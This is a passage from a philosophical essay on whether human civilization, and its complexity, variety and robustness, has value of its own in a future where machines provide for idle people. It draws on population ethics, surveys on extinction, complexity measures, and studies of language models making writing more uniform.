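Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that greedy neutrality is a problem for Frick's own conclusion. If an added life can cancel out Ann's loss, added lives might also cancel out a good such as humanity's survival. Humanity survives only if new people are born, and their arrival could leave the world neither better nor worse overall, despite the value that survival adds. This is a serious difficulty when we compare survival with extinction, but it does not arise for the two societies of ten million people, because neither has extra people and Frick allows that we can compare populations of equal size even if their members differ.

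Most of the capacities on Frick's list would still exist in version 2, whose idle residents can talk, reason and tell right from wrong. So his argument supports valuing humanity, but by itself gives little reason to object to version 2. But he also imagines separate generations of people, each starting from scratch with no idea that anyone came before. The species would survive, he says, but we would have lost much of what we mean by "humanity". Frick comes close to premise 1 here, since these people lack the inheritance that a civilization requires.

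### Whether humanity could outlive its civilization

In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument uses the word to mean both individual humans and humanity as a whole. We can cherish humans without wanting more of them, because their number can vary, but there is only one humanity. If we cherish only the humans and need not create more, we may let humanity die out, a conclusion Frick told her he did not intend. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx of Giza. A forest lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die, whereas we can preserve the Sphinx without carving another.

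The forest example seems to support Frick's view. A forester can replace dead trees without wanting a second forest, or a more crowded one. A civilization also needs new members to last, but unlike trees, they must learn something from the old ones.

Finneron-Burns describes several cases in which people survive but humanity arguably does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, everyone's life is wretched. In a third, "the Stupid Virus", an infection destroys people's ability to reason, so they can no longer produce art, science or complex language. She adds that dependence on technology might have the same effect. She defines humanity as requiring human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so by her definition it has ended in all three cases.

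Version 2 most resembles the case of dependence on technology, but it need not be as extreme, because its residents have stopped using their abilities, whereas the virus takes people's abilities away. When machines first take over the hospitals, the retired surgeons can still operate. Seventy years later nobody can, though a child born then could learn surgery if someone taught her. Human surgery has disappeared, but humanity has survived on any definition that depends on what people are able to learn. If the same happened to law, farming and music, humanity would have outlived its civilization. Finneron-Burns's definition gives a less certain answer, because it requires culture, and it is unclear whether watching machine-made films is enough.

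Someone could therefore value humanity highly and find nothing missing from version 2 except, perhaps, some well-being. Other people would find much missing, because they care about what humans achieve. Derek Parfit described people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. They would consider version 2 not much better than extinction.

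That reaction need not support premise 1 either. As Mogensen explains, perfectionists hold that excellence in fields such as art, science, politics and sport is valuable in itself, and that a person might sacrifice well-being for it. Achilles, for example, gave up a long, contented life at home for a short and glorious one at Troy. A perfectionist can reject version 2 because nobody in it does anything excellent, which would be a loss in individual lives.

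Mogensen thinks it more plausible to average perfectionist value than to add it up. His example is the film director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same reasoning, a thousand idle and comfortable years would lower humanity's average, and a perfectionist might even prefer extinction to such a future. But some perfectionists judge people by how fully they develop the nature of their species, so this objection could cease to apply if idleness lasted long enough to change human nature. Mogensen observes that these perfectionists would have nothing to regret in the Eloi, the feeble descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, because the Eloi have no higher faculties left to neglect, a conclusion he finds hard to believe.

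### Conserving what already exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Cohen describes two ways to value a thing for more than the amount of value in it. One is to value it as the particular thing it is, as villagers might value their medieval church even after an architect has offered them a finer building. The other is to value it because of its relation to oneself, as a widow might value the church because she was married there. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

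This argument applies directly to institutions. Suppose machines could run a fairer and faster legal system than the English courts. Someone who only wanted the most value would make the exchange, whereas someone with Cohen's bias would have a reason to hesitate, and would have similar reasons about the universities and the theatres. Cohen thus supports valuing many parts of a civilization, and supports valuing the whole if a civilization is itself a particular valuable thing. (Whether his bias also favours humans over machines is a separate matter.)

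Cohen's argument supports keeping only what exists, however. According to Mogensen, Cohen intends the bias to apply also to valuable things that come to exist in future. After three centuries of version 2, the residents might love a machine-made literature, and by Cohen's reasoning they should keep it. His argument may therefore give them no reason to leave version 2, even though it gives us a reason not to enter it.

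Philosophers disagree about how to explain the bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that people who judge acts by the value of their outcomes can say that historical significance gives a thing final value, as it does for Lincoln's pen. The medieval church may then be worth more than the finer building, so the villagers sacrifice no value by keeping it. This explanation would suit premise 1, since a civilization also has historical significance.

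Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems in two versions of the conservative view, which he calls existential and attitudinal, and proposes "object-affecting" conservatism to solve them. As the name suggests, this version focuses on how things affect the object itself. Applied to a civilization, it would bring the argument closer to what is good *for* the civilization, which premise 1 does not mention.

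Cohen excludes unjust social arrangements from what he wants to conserve, even if they are valuable in some respects. Mogensen doubts whether humanity itself should be conserved. Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would be no special tragedy if humankind ended. Over the past five hundred years, humans have also been wiping out other species at rates at least as high as those of earlier mass extinctions, which anyone with a conservative outlook has reason to mind.

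These doubts extend to civilizations, which have had slave markets as well as concert halls. A defender can answer that we should keep the concert halls and welcome the end of the slave markets. But this values the parts of a civilization separately, so the defender still has to explain why the civilization as a whole has value.

### Practices that need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew you would live out your natural life, but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your death. He also considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where nobody dies early but no more babies are born. He expects many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that could take decades to help anyone. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value depends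 on other people living after us.

In version 2, other people live after us. That may be enough for the cancer researcher, who wants patients to recover and can be glad if a machine finds the cure. But a violin maker who has spent forty years teaching apprentices, or a rabbi who expects her congregation's grandchildren to argue over the same texts, also needs successors who take part. Scheffler's reasoning gives these people a complaint about version 2, but only on behalf of the particular practices they care about. A welfarist can also accept this reasoning completely, since it describes how *our* lives would go worse if we expected nobody to carry on.

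Scheffler went further in 2018, when, according to Fanciullo, he argued that we have reasons, independent of our own attachments, to extend the chain of human generations under conditions in which people can flourish. These reasons come from the value of humanity, so Scheffler reaches the same position as Frick.

Fanciullo also discusses Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who argue that letting humanity die out would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations. They think those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. Version 2 meets that condition, though it would do worse by the standard of Jonathan Knutzen's "Unfinished Business", which appeals to projects humanity has yet to complete.

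### The welfarist objection

A welfarist can explain all these reactions without premise 1. People have always depended on their civilization for food, safety and company, so they naturally come to love it. A miser who spends his life needing money ends up loving the coins themselves, and someone who mourns a lost civilization may be making the same mistake, loving for its own sake something that was valuable only for what it did for people. The feeling persists when we are asked to assume that everyone is equally well off, because making that assumption doesn't remove the attachment. A civilization feels nothing when it ends, and giving it weight of its own implies that people should sometimes accept worse lives for the sake of something that does nobody any good.

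This explanation fits Bostrom's remark that we usually grant corporations and states only instrumental value, and Nozick's denial that a society has a good of its own. A civilization is larger and more loosely organized than a state, but it is hard to see how either difference could give it a value that a state lacks.

One reply is that Bostrom chose organizations that people set up to do a job, which we naturally judge by how well they do it. Languages and musical traditions are different. When the last speaker of a language dies, people often regret its loss, even if her grandchildren are content and speak another language fluently. The welfarist will say that this is the miser's mistake again. But explaining how an attachment arose does not settle whether its object deserves it. We can also explain why parents care about their children's welfare, by pointing out that parents who didn't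 care left fewer descendants, and nobody infers that children's welfare is worthless.

A defender can also hold that a civilization, like Korsgaard's luxurious instruments, has final value only under a certain condition, in this case that people take part in it and live reasonably well. This view does not imply that a civilization would be worth keeping in an empty or wretched world. Finneron-Burns notes that if humanity is something separate from individual people, its good may still conflict with theirs, for example if people had to give up meat, travel and washing machines so that humanity could last longer. But anyone with more than one value faces such conflicts, and the serious difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each side.

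Fanciullo bases his case against additional value views on that difficulty. He imagines an indefinitely large future population, but a thousand lives are enough to illustrate the argument. Suppose a life scores +1 if it is barely worth living and −1 if it is just short of worth living. If all thousand lives score +1, survival is better than extinction. If all score −1, Fanciullo assumes that even people who think humanity has additional value would prefer extinction. If the good lives become bad ones, one at a time, total welfare falls to 0 when there are 500 of each, and to −2 when there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. The question is whether that last future is still better than extinction.

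If a defender says no, Fanciullo argues, humanity's special value must be tiny, since a single life can cancel it. If the defender says yes, survival must still stop being better at some lower number of good lives. Someone who sets humanity's additional value at 100 will place that point at 450 good lives, and someone who sets it at 300 will place it at 350. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose either figure. A welfarist doesn't need to choose one, because on that view survival is better whenever total welfare is positive.

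The defender might say instead that extinction and the future with 499 good lives are "imprecisely equal". In an example Fanciullo borrows from Parfit, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet one more paper would not have put Einstein ahead. But a future of a thousand bad lives is still worse than extinction. So at some number of good lives the verdict must change from "imprecisely equal" to "worse", and Fanciullo finds no principled place for that change either.

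Fanciullo does not claim to have refuted additional value views. He accepts that humanity's value might have a definite weight that we cannot discover, but thinks our inability to discover it should make us suspicious of these views when a simpler one is available.

The welfarist's view is simple only because it starts with a welfare score for each life. To assign those scores, someone has to decide things like how many weeks of illness a happy friendship makes up for, and there is no obvious formula for that.

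Answering "no" at 499 good lives also doesn't show that the additional value is tiny. Suppose a civilization adds 1,000 units of value whenever total welfare is zero or more, and nothing when it is negative. Survival would then be better than extinction whenever welfare was positive, as it would be without the 1,000 units, and worse whenever welfare was negative. We could therefore never learn how large the additional value was by comparing survival with extinction. The additional value would matter when we compared two societies whose members all live well, such as version 2 and a human-run society. Admittedly, it is odd that one unhappy life could eliminate all 1,000 units. A defender would probably prefer the value to shrink gradually as lives get worse, and would then have to choose a rate. So Fanciullo can still call the view arbitrary, but his argument gives no reason to think that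 a civilization's value is small.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Much here rests on intuition, and the closest research on how many people share it is about human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to test whether people think it *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Someone who chooses the second finds extinction uniquely bad.

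The researchers gave each group a different version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third group read a reminder about long-term consequences. A "utopia" group read that humanity would have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way, unless it died out.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
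|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Each figure is the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. All the differences from the basic question are statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked the basic question think mainly of the deaths and neglect the future that extinction would prevent.

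The utopia result may not support premise 1, because the future that participants read about also had no war, crime or depression, and its people were much happier than people today. A welfarist would regret losing that future as much as anyone. The same participants also read that, if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost for ever, and we cannot tell which of these details influenced their answers. The other versions don't separate the two explanations, because human extinction always ends both future good lives and human civilization. More people found extinction uniquely bad for zebras than for humans, and zebras have no civilization, so part of the reaction to human extinction may be to the disappearance of a species.

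More recent surveys, reported by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people for their reasons. Between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Among the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The loss of progress comes closest to premise 1, although people may value progress because it makes lives better. On average, respondents considered extinction bad even when it involved no suffering.

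To separate the value of a civilization from the welfare of its members, researchers would have to describe a future in which people are numerous, safe and happy but have left their knowledge and arts entirely to machines. They could then ask whether it is any worse than a future in which people are equally happy and still carry on both themselves.

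## Complexity as an end

Premise 2 lists complexity among the features that help give a civilization its final value. To assess the premise, we need to know what makes one society more complex than another. Scientists have several measures of complexity, and a society can score very high on one and close to zero on another.

### Variety, disorder and organization

The easiest thing to measure is variety. Suppose a society has ten occupations, and p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of people in each. The Shannon entropy of these shares, named after the American mathematician Claude Shannon, is

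H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀).

Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, gives the effective number of occupations, which is the number of equally common occupations that would have the same entropy. If ten occupations each have 10 per cent of the people, H is about 2.30 and the effective number is 10. If one has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, H is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65, although there are still ten occupations. If machines did most of the work and 91 per cent of people spent their days watching films, the effective number among humans might be similarly low.

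The effective number measures variety but does not measure organization. In one town with ten equal trades, the baker needs the miller's flour and the miller needs the smith's tools. In another society, people in the same ten trades live on ten separate islands, are fed by machines, and never meet. The effective number is 10 in both places.

Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) points out that a long series of coin tosses scores very high on this measure because no program can compress it, even though it has no structure.

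If everyone in a society of ten million people rolled a ten-sided die each morning to determine that day's job, the effective number of occupations would be 10, the maximum. Recording everyone's job for the day would take about 33 million bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that could reproduce the list. By both measures this society would be extremely complex, but people would be assigned jobs they hadn't been trained to do, such as a baker assigned to perform surgery.

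The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity to deal with such cases. It counts only the information in a thing's regularities and leaves out whatever is random. In the version that Ay and colleagues define, a theory of some data is a rule that gives every possible outcome a probability. The theory's total information is

Σ = K + H,

where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and H is the entropy, here in binary digits, which measures how much the rule leaves to chance. A good theory makes the actual data a typical outcome, and its total information is close to the algorithmic complexity of the data. The effective complexity is the K of the simplest good theory.

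For the dice society, one theory lists every person's job, so K is about 33 million and H is zero. Another theory is that everyone has one of ten jobs, at random, so K is tiny and H is about 33 million. K plus H is nearly the same for both, and the second theory is far simpler, so the society's effective complexity is close to zero.

Logical depth, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a description from its shortest program. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that a random string isn't deep, and that a deep object has regularities that take a lot of computation to exploit. The shortest program for the dice society more or less contains the list and only has to print it, so the society isn't deep.

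| Society | Variety | Algorithmic complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone farms | Lowest | Low | Low | Low |
| Dice assign jobs daily | Highest | Highest | Low | Low |
| People train for jobs and rely on each other | High | High | Higher | Probably higher |

The last row is a judgement, since no general method can compute algorithmic complexity or logical depth. That judgement seems right because a short rule would not capture who trained whom, which trades supply which and why the smith's daughter became a judge.

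Effective complexity comes closest to the organized complexity in premise 2, but the two differ. A royal court with four hundred rules about who may wear which hat could have the same effective complexity as a legal system, even though little depends on the court's rules. Logical depth also fails to capture value that depends on a thing's history, such as the value of Lincoln's pen. A perfect copy of a language's grammar and vocabulary would have the same logical depth as the original, even if someone made it in an afternoon.

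### How historians measure complexity

Historians cannot compute the shortest program that describes a society such as ancient Egypt, so they estimate complexity by counting things that leave evidence. Turchin, Currie, Whitehouse and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used the Seshat databank to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between cases as possible. A single combination captured about three-quarters of the variation.

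The nine characteristics are a society's population, territory, capital population, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. They do not include music, dance or unwritten poetry. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) recalculated how strongly each of the nine correlates with the main dimension in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. Population had the highest correlation (0.93), followed by texts (0.92) and levels of hierarchy (0.90), and money had the lowest (0.80). So societies that score high on this dimension are mostly large ones with many ranks of officials and good records.

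Other research has a similar emphasis. According to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, researchers throughout the social sciences still use the number of levels of authority above the local community as a measure of complexity. *The two types of society* reanalyzes the Seshat variables with a different statistical method and largely replicates the earlier findings. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the choice of method, but the reanalysis uses the same 51 variables and therefore the same idea of complexity.

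Shin and colleagues also found a pattern that a single dimension of complexity misses. On average, societies first grew mainly in size, then improved their writing, texts and money, and then grew in size again. Societies took different paths through the middle stage but looked more alike in the last. This may be because the most developed societies had reached the top of scales designed for pre-modern ones. But if the convergence is real, societies became more alike as they grew more complex, and someone who valued both complexity and variety would have to choose between them.

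A society that machines provide for could score very well on the Seshat characteristics. Its population and territory need not shrink, and none of the characteristics depends on whether a person or a machine keeps the records. To tell whether human civilization has lost complexity, a researcher would have to count only what people do themselves.

### Humboldt and Mill on variety

The Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt believed that the proper end of a human being is to develop all of his powers into a harmonious whole. Mill quotes him with approval in *On Liberty*. Humboldt thought this development needs freedom and "a variety of situations". A girl who grows up among sailors, weavers and priests, for example, has more ways of life to compare than one who grows up among weavers alone. Together, freedom and variety produce "individual vigour and manifold diversity".

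Mill's reasons for wanting variety mostly concern its effects too. He argued that different "experiments of living" show which ways of life are worth adopting, and that people need different conditions to flourish. He also thought that Europe owed its progress entirely to its "plurality of paths", since nations and classes that had developed differently could learn from each other. As evidence he contrasted Europe with "the whole East", particularly China, where he believed custom had crushed individuality and halted progress. This is bad history, so it gives the claim little support.

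Humboldt and Mill give strong support to the claim that variety is useful, but only weak support to the claim that it has final value. Mill seems to go further in one remark, where he wants the public to welcome differences "even though not for the better". This could mean that variety is good for its own sake. But he adds that some differences may *appear* to people to be for the worse, which suggests a more cautious reading, that we should tolerate unpromising differences because we are poor judges of which will turn out well. That reading also fits what he says about experiments.

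### Nozick's organic unity

Nozick came closer to premise 2 in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he suggested that a thing's intrinsic value mostly depends on its degree of organic unity. Moore's principle of organic unities, by contrast, does not specify which wholes are valuable. Wang (2007) explains in *A Philosophical Investigation of the Myth of Organic Unity* that Nozick meant unity in diversity. Organic unity rises with either the diversity of the parts or how tightly they are unified, if the other is held fixed. Forty musicians playing a symphony have a good deal of both, whereas they would have unity but little diversity if they all played the same note, and diversity but no unity if each played a different piece.

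Nozick never set out his argument formally, but *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), a blog post, reconstructs it. People rank things by value in art, science, biology and elsewhere. They prefer paintings that unify varied material and theories that explain varied data, and they value human beings above worms. Degree of organic unity best explains these rankings, so it probably underlies our judgements of value.

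The blogger thinks Nozick gives too little evidence that people's rankings follow organic unity. Nozick cites writers who agree with him but does not survey the fields or discuss dissenting views. The blogger prefers films with simple plots, and is repelled by the thought of ranking human lives by how well they unify diverse elements. Simon Hailwood, who wrote a book about Nozick, objects that Nozick does not explain in enough detail how unity and diversity are related. If Hailwood is right, we cannot say whether a close-knit village has more organic unity than a varied but quarrelsome city.

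Nozick tentatively hoped that organic unity might account for 90 per cent of the differences in intrinsic value, and thought even 60 per cent would be a good start. He did not argue that civilizations have final value; applying organic unity to a whole civilization is part of the reconstruction. His earlier denial that a society has a good of its own is compatible with civilizations having final value, because something can be good even if nothing is good *for* it.

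### Hurka's perfectionism

In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka used a similar idea to describe a good human life as one that brings many contrasting elements into one structure. A woman who runs a clinic, raises two children and translates poetry has a better life, in this respect, if these activities support one another than if she merely alternates between them.

Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, also explains why complexity might make achievements better. Many writers especially value goals that extend over long periods, involve many people and require achieving many smaller goals along the way. Ridding a country of malaria, for example, requires draining marshes, training nurses and persuading villagers. If machines do all this, people still get the health benefits but lose the achievement. But this is again a loss in individual lives, those of the nurses and engineers.

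Hurka mentions two possible values that belong to groups or wholes. First, a society may do best when its people excel in a wide variety of fields, which may be part of what we admire about ancient Greece. Second, environmentalists find value in an ecosystem such as a rainforest because of how its living things support each other and the life of the whole. Hurka sees no reason in principle why such wholes cannot have value, and thinks this may be another instance of organic unity. The ecosystem is the best model for premise 2. If a forest can have final value because its trees, fungi and insects depend on each other, perhaps a town can have it because its miller, baker and smith do.

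### Four hard cases

Suppose a country's tax code has grown for a century. An exemption for horse breeders relies on a definition of "farm", which relies on a table of land values, and a change to any of them alters thousands of tax bills. The code has many different parts that depend on one another, so it is complex in the required sense. Yet if parliament replaced it with a ten-page law that raised the same money just as fairly, hardly anyone would think that the world had lost something of final value. Nozick could reply that the old code had diversity without much unity, since only the accidents of past lobbying connected the horse breeders' exemption to the rest.

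That reply doesn't work for a well-run but pointless bureaucracy, such as a ministry of forty thousand clerks in twelve grades who only check one another's forms. The ministry has both unity and diversity, yet it still seems worthless. According to Wang, Nozick distinguished organic unity from merely *organized* unity, and his example of the latter was the concentration camp, which is highly organized but aims to destroy organic unity. This distinction doesn't exclude the ministry, because the clerks aren't destroying anything. Hurka raises a parallel doubt about individuals, since a person can be as unified around evil ends as around good ones. Organization seems to take much of its value from what people use it to do.

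The third case is a small society with rich art. The Aka, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering in the forests of Central Africa, have little formal hierarchy. They sing in several parts, and each singer varies her own line while fitting it to the others. A scale based on population, officials and texts would put the Aka near the bottom, but their singing is almost a textbook example of unity in diversity. A defender of premise 2 should therefore look for complexity in a society's practices rather than its administration. This also avoids the unattractive implication that an empire is worth more than a band of foragers just because it has more ranks.

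The last case is an intricate machine system with nobody in it, such as Bostrom's uninhabited society. The comparison with ecosystems works less well here. Hurka imagines that you are the last human being and can set off a bomb that will destroy all other life for ever. Many people think this would be seriously wrong, even though no human would be left to miss the plants and animals. If the bomb would instead destroy an automated port that was as intricate as a rainforest and would go on moving empty containers for centuries, few people would feel the same duty to spare it. Part of the difference is that the forest's animals can feel, but many people would also rather spare a forest with no animals than the port. This suggests that they value life, or perhaps its history or beauty, more than intricacy.

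All four cases would better fit a narrower premise, that complexity has final value only in practices that people carry on themselves and that achieve something worthwhile. This would include the Aka's songs and exclude the pointless ministry and the empty port. The restriction is not arbitrary, since Hurka attributes a view of the same form to Mill. On that view, reading poetry adds little to a life without pleasure, and pleasure adds little without some such activity, but the two together are very good.

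### Complexity as a cost

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies grow more complex to solve problems, adding officials, specialists and regulations. These additions require resources, and each tends to bring a smaller benefit than the last because societies usually make the easiest and most productive ones first.

A valley might hire three canal inspectors and pay each 10 tonnes of grain a year. If the first increases the harvest by 100 tonnes, the second by 40 and the third by only 5, the third makes the valley more complex but 5 tonnes poorer. Tainter thought whole societies could reach this point. The later Roman Empire, one of his main examples, raised taxes to pay for a larger army and administration but gained little beyond keeping what it already had. When complexity uses more resources than it brings in, returning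 to a simpler society can be a sensible way for many of its members to economize.

Something expensive can still have final value, as a cathedral might. But Tainter's account explains how societies could become complex without anyone valuing complexity for its own sake. It also suggests that we may admire complexity because large, specialized societies tend to have libraries, observatories and trained musicians.

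To separate the value of complexity from the value of what usually accompanies it, compare two towns with equally good music, schools and friendships, and equally happy and skilled people. One town runs its affairs through three committees and the other through thirty, all of which depend on each other's decisions. If complexity were valuable as an end, the second town would be better in one respect. Most people would probably see no advantage in its extra complexity. If the towns instead had the same number of committees but one had no music, we would notice the loss at once.

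This test is less decisive for the variety of a society's practices. Suppose both towns have excellent music, but one has a single style, while the other has six that borrow from each other. Many people would think the second town culturally richer, even if its residents enjoyed music no more than those in the first. So when we hold the other goods fixed, some of us still prefer variety but no longer prefer intricate organization.

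Tainter's argument also fits Heath's point that practical needs shape a society's practices, since irrigation boards and guilds may not outlast the problems they were built to solve. But machines would remove the burden of maintaining complexity. A valley with unlimited grain could support any number of choirs, though its people might not bother to form them.

### Whether language models narrow human variety

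Mill thought variety was already shrinking in 1859, because people of different ranks and trades had begun to read the same things, go to the same places and hope for the same things. He blamed education, commerce and easier travel, among other causes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could have a similar effect on writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) says that over a billion people have adopted them and use them mostly to write, edit and generate ideas.

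*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 2,200 college admissions essays, which measured how many ideas each additional essay contributed that were not already in the collection. Essays by people added more new ideas than essays by GPT-4. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), collections of machine-written texts accumulate new content more slowly than human-written ones, even when researchers change the prompts or settings to encourage variety.

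These comparisons show what might happen if models replaced human writers. In other experiments, people used models for help. In 2023, Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained further on human feedback. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), they found that essays by different people became less diverse when written with the further-trained model. Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more like one another. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but different users' ideas became more alike, apparently because the model gave them similar suggestions.

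Sourati and colleagues analysed the largest dataset among these studies, 880,000 text records, and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex while preserving its core content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* adds randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the model's help, making differences between the groups easier to attribute to the model. It reports that models make people's writing more alike and can also influence the views they express.

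The size of these effects is uncertain. Researchers often measure similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) criticizes this measure for its sensitivity to text length. If people write longer texts when a model helps them, the measure might change even if their ideas do not. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a prominent claim that different models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The result can also depend on which kind of variety researchers measure. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* mentions a study in which training models to follow instructions increased the variety of their vocabulary but reduced the variety of their sentence structure and meaning.

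These studies all measure variety, so they cannot show whether a society is becoming less organized. But they do illustrate how a whole could lose something even though none of its parts gets worse. In an invented example, a thousand writers each produce a slightly better story with a model's help, but the collection contains 200 different plots instead of 400. The writers are all pleased, and readers who get through ten stories a year never notice the difference, so a welfarist has little reason to object unless the missing plots would have led to something people would have enjoyed. Someone who values variety for its own sake would say that the collection is worse in one respect.

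Machines need not narrow the range of people's ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general-purpose assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, while several assistants with different roles may expose them to a wider range, though they may also be distracting. Its experiment compares people writing with no assistant, one general assistant or two specialized ones. If having more assistants does preserve variety, part of the narrowing comes from many people consulting the same one.

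## Robustness as an end or as insurance

People who all rely on one assistant are also all stuck if it breaks down. A society's ability to cope with such breakdowns is part of its robustness, the next feature in premise 2. "Robustness" usually refers to three capacities, which we need to separate when machines supply a society.

Robustness of supply means the machines keep delivering through storms, faults and shortages. Social robustness means people's institutions and relationships survive a disputed election or an epidemic while the deliveries continue. Independence means people could manage if the deliveries stopped. A hospital whose generator never fails has a robust supply of power, but its staff may still work badly together in an epidemic, and its surgeons may be unable to finish an operation by torchlight.

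### How the Machine stops

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a society that loses its independence long before the Machine stops supplying it. People live underground and depend on the Machine even for air. The authorities kill babies who seem likely to be strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be unhappy there. Later they abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and only a few lecturers complain. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died, and each successor has mastered only part of the directions they left.

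For years a Mending Apparatus repairs every fault. Then the music develops strange sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water starts to stink. People complain about each fault and then get used to it. One night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. As the light and air get worse, people in Sumatra are asked to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Finally everything stops and the people underground die, but a few outcasts they had believed dead are still alive on the surface.

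The society in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" seems robust until near the end of the story. When the beds fail, a popular lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for the Mending Apparatus to recover, and his audience applauds. Patience usually helps people through a crisis, but here it lets them adapt to faults that somebody should have repaired.

No modern city is independent either. Its residents would soon go hungry if food deliveries stopped, and few could repair a power station. But farmers and engineers elsewhere could help, so humanity as a whole can still repair what it depends on. In Forster's story almost nobody can, and the same would eventually be true in version 2 of the machine-provided society, where people are idle and machines direct everything. The people of version 4, who are active and in charge, might keep enough of these skills to cope.

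### A fatal weakness that never matters

If robustness has final value, a robust civilization should be better in one respect than a fragile one, even if the fragility never causes any harm. Two civilizations could have identical histories for ten thousand years, until an exploding star destroys them both. In one of them, every field grows a strain of wheat that a certain fungus would wipe out, and everyone would starve if the fungus arrived. It never does, and nobody learns of the danger.

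On one view, the two civilizations are equally good, because robustness is only insurance. A homeowner who pays for fire insurance for forty years and never has a fire was sensible to buy it, but it didn't make the house nicer to live in. Robustness can still be worth a great deal before we know whether it will be needed. If a civilization adds value v each year and has the same chance p of ending in any year, its expected total value is v/p. Cutting the annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises its expected lifetime from 1,000 years to 10,000, and its expected value tenfold. If v is negative, as it might be for an empire built on slavery, making the empire more robust makes things worse, as we would expect if robustness took its value from whatever it protects.

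The argument for valuing robustness even if it is never needed is that some goods depend on what *would* happen in circumstances that never arise, an idea the philosopher Philip Pettit defends in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). Someone who would have abandoned you if you had lost your job is not much of a friend, even if you never lose it. Pettit's earlier *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a civilization that eats only because its machines keep choosing to feed it is at their mercy in a way that a self-reliant one is not, even if neither ever goes hungry.

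This is a good reason to value self-reliance, but not to value robustness in general. A fungus can't dominate or betray anyone. If we replaced it with machines that could cut off the food any day but never did, the civilization would be just as fragile, but many more people would probably find something wrong with it, because they would object to one group's power over another. The people of version 4 might be just as unable to farm, but if they really direct the machines, only a fault could cut off their food.

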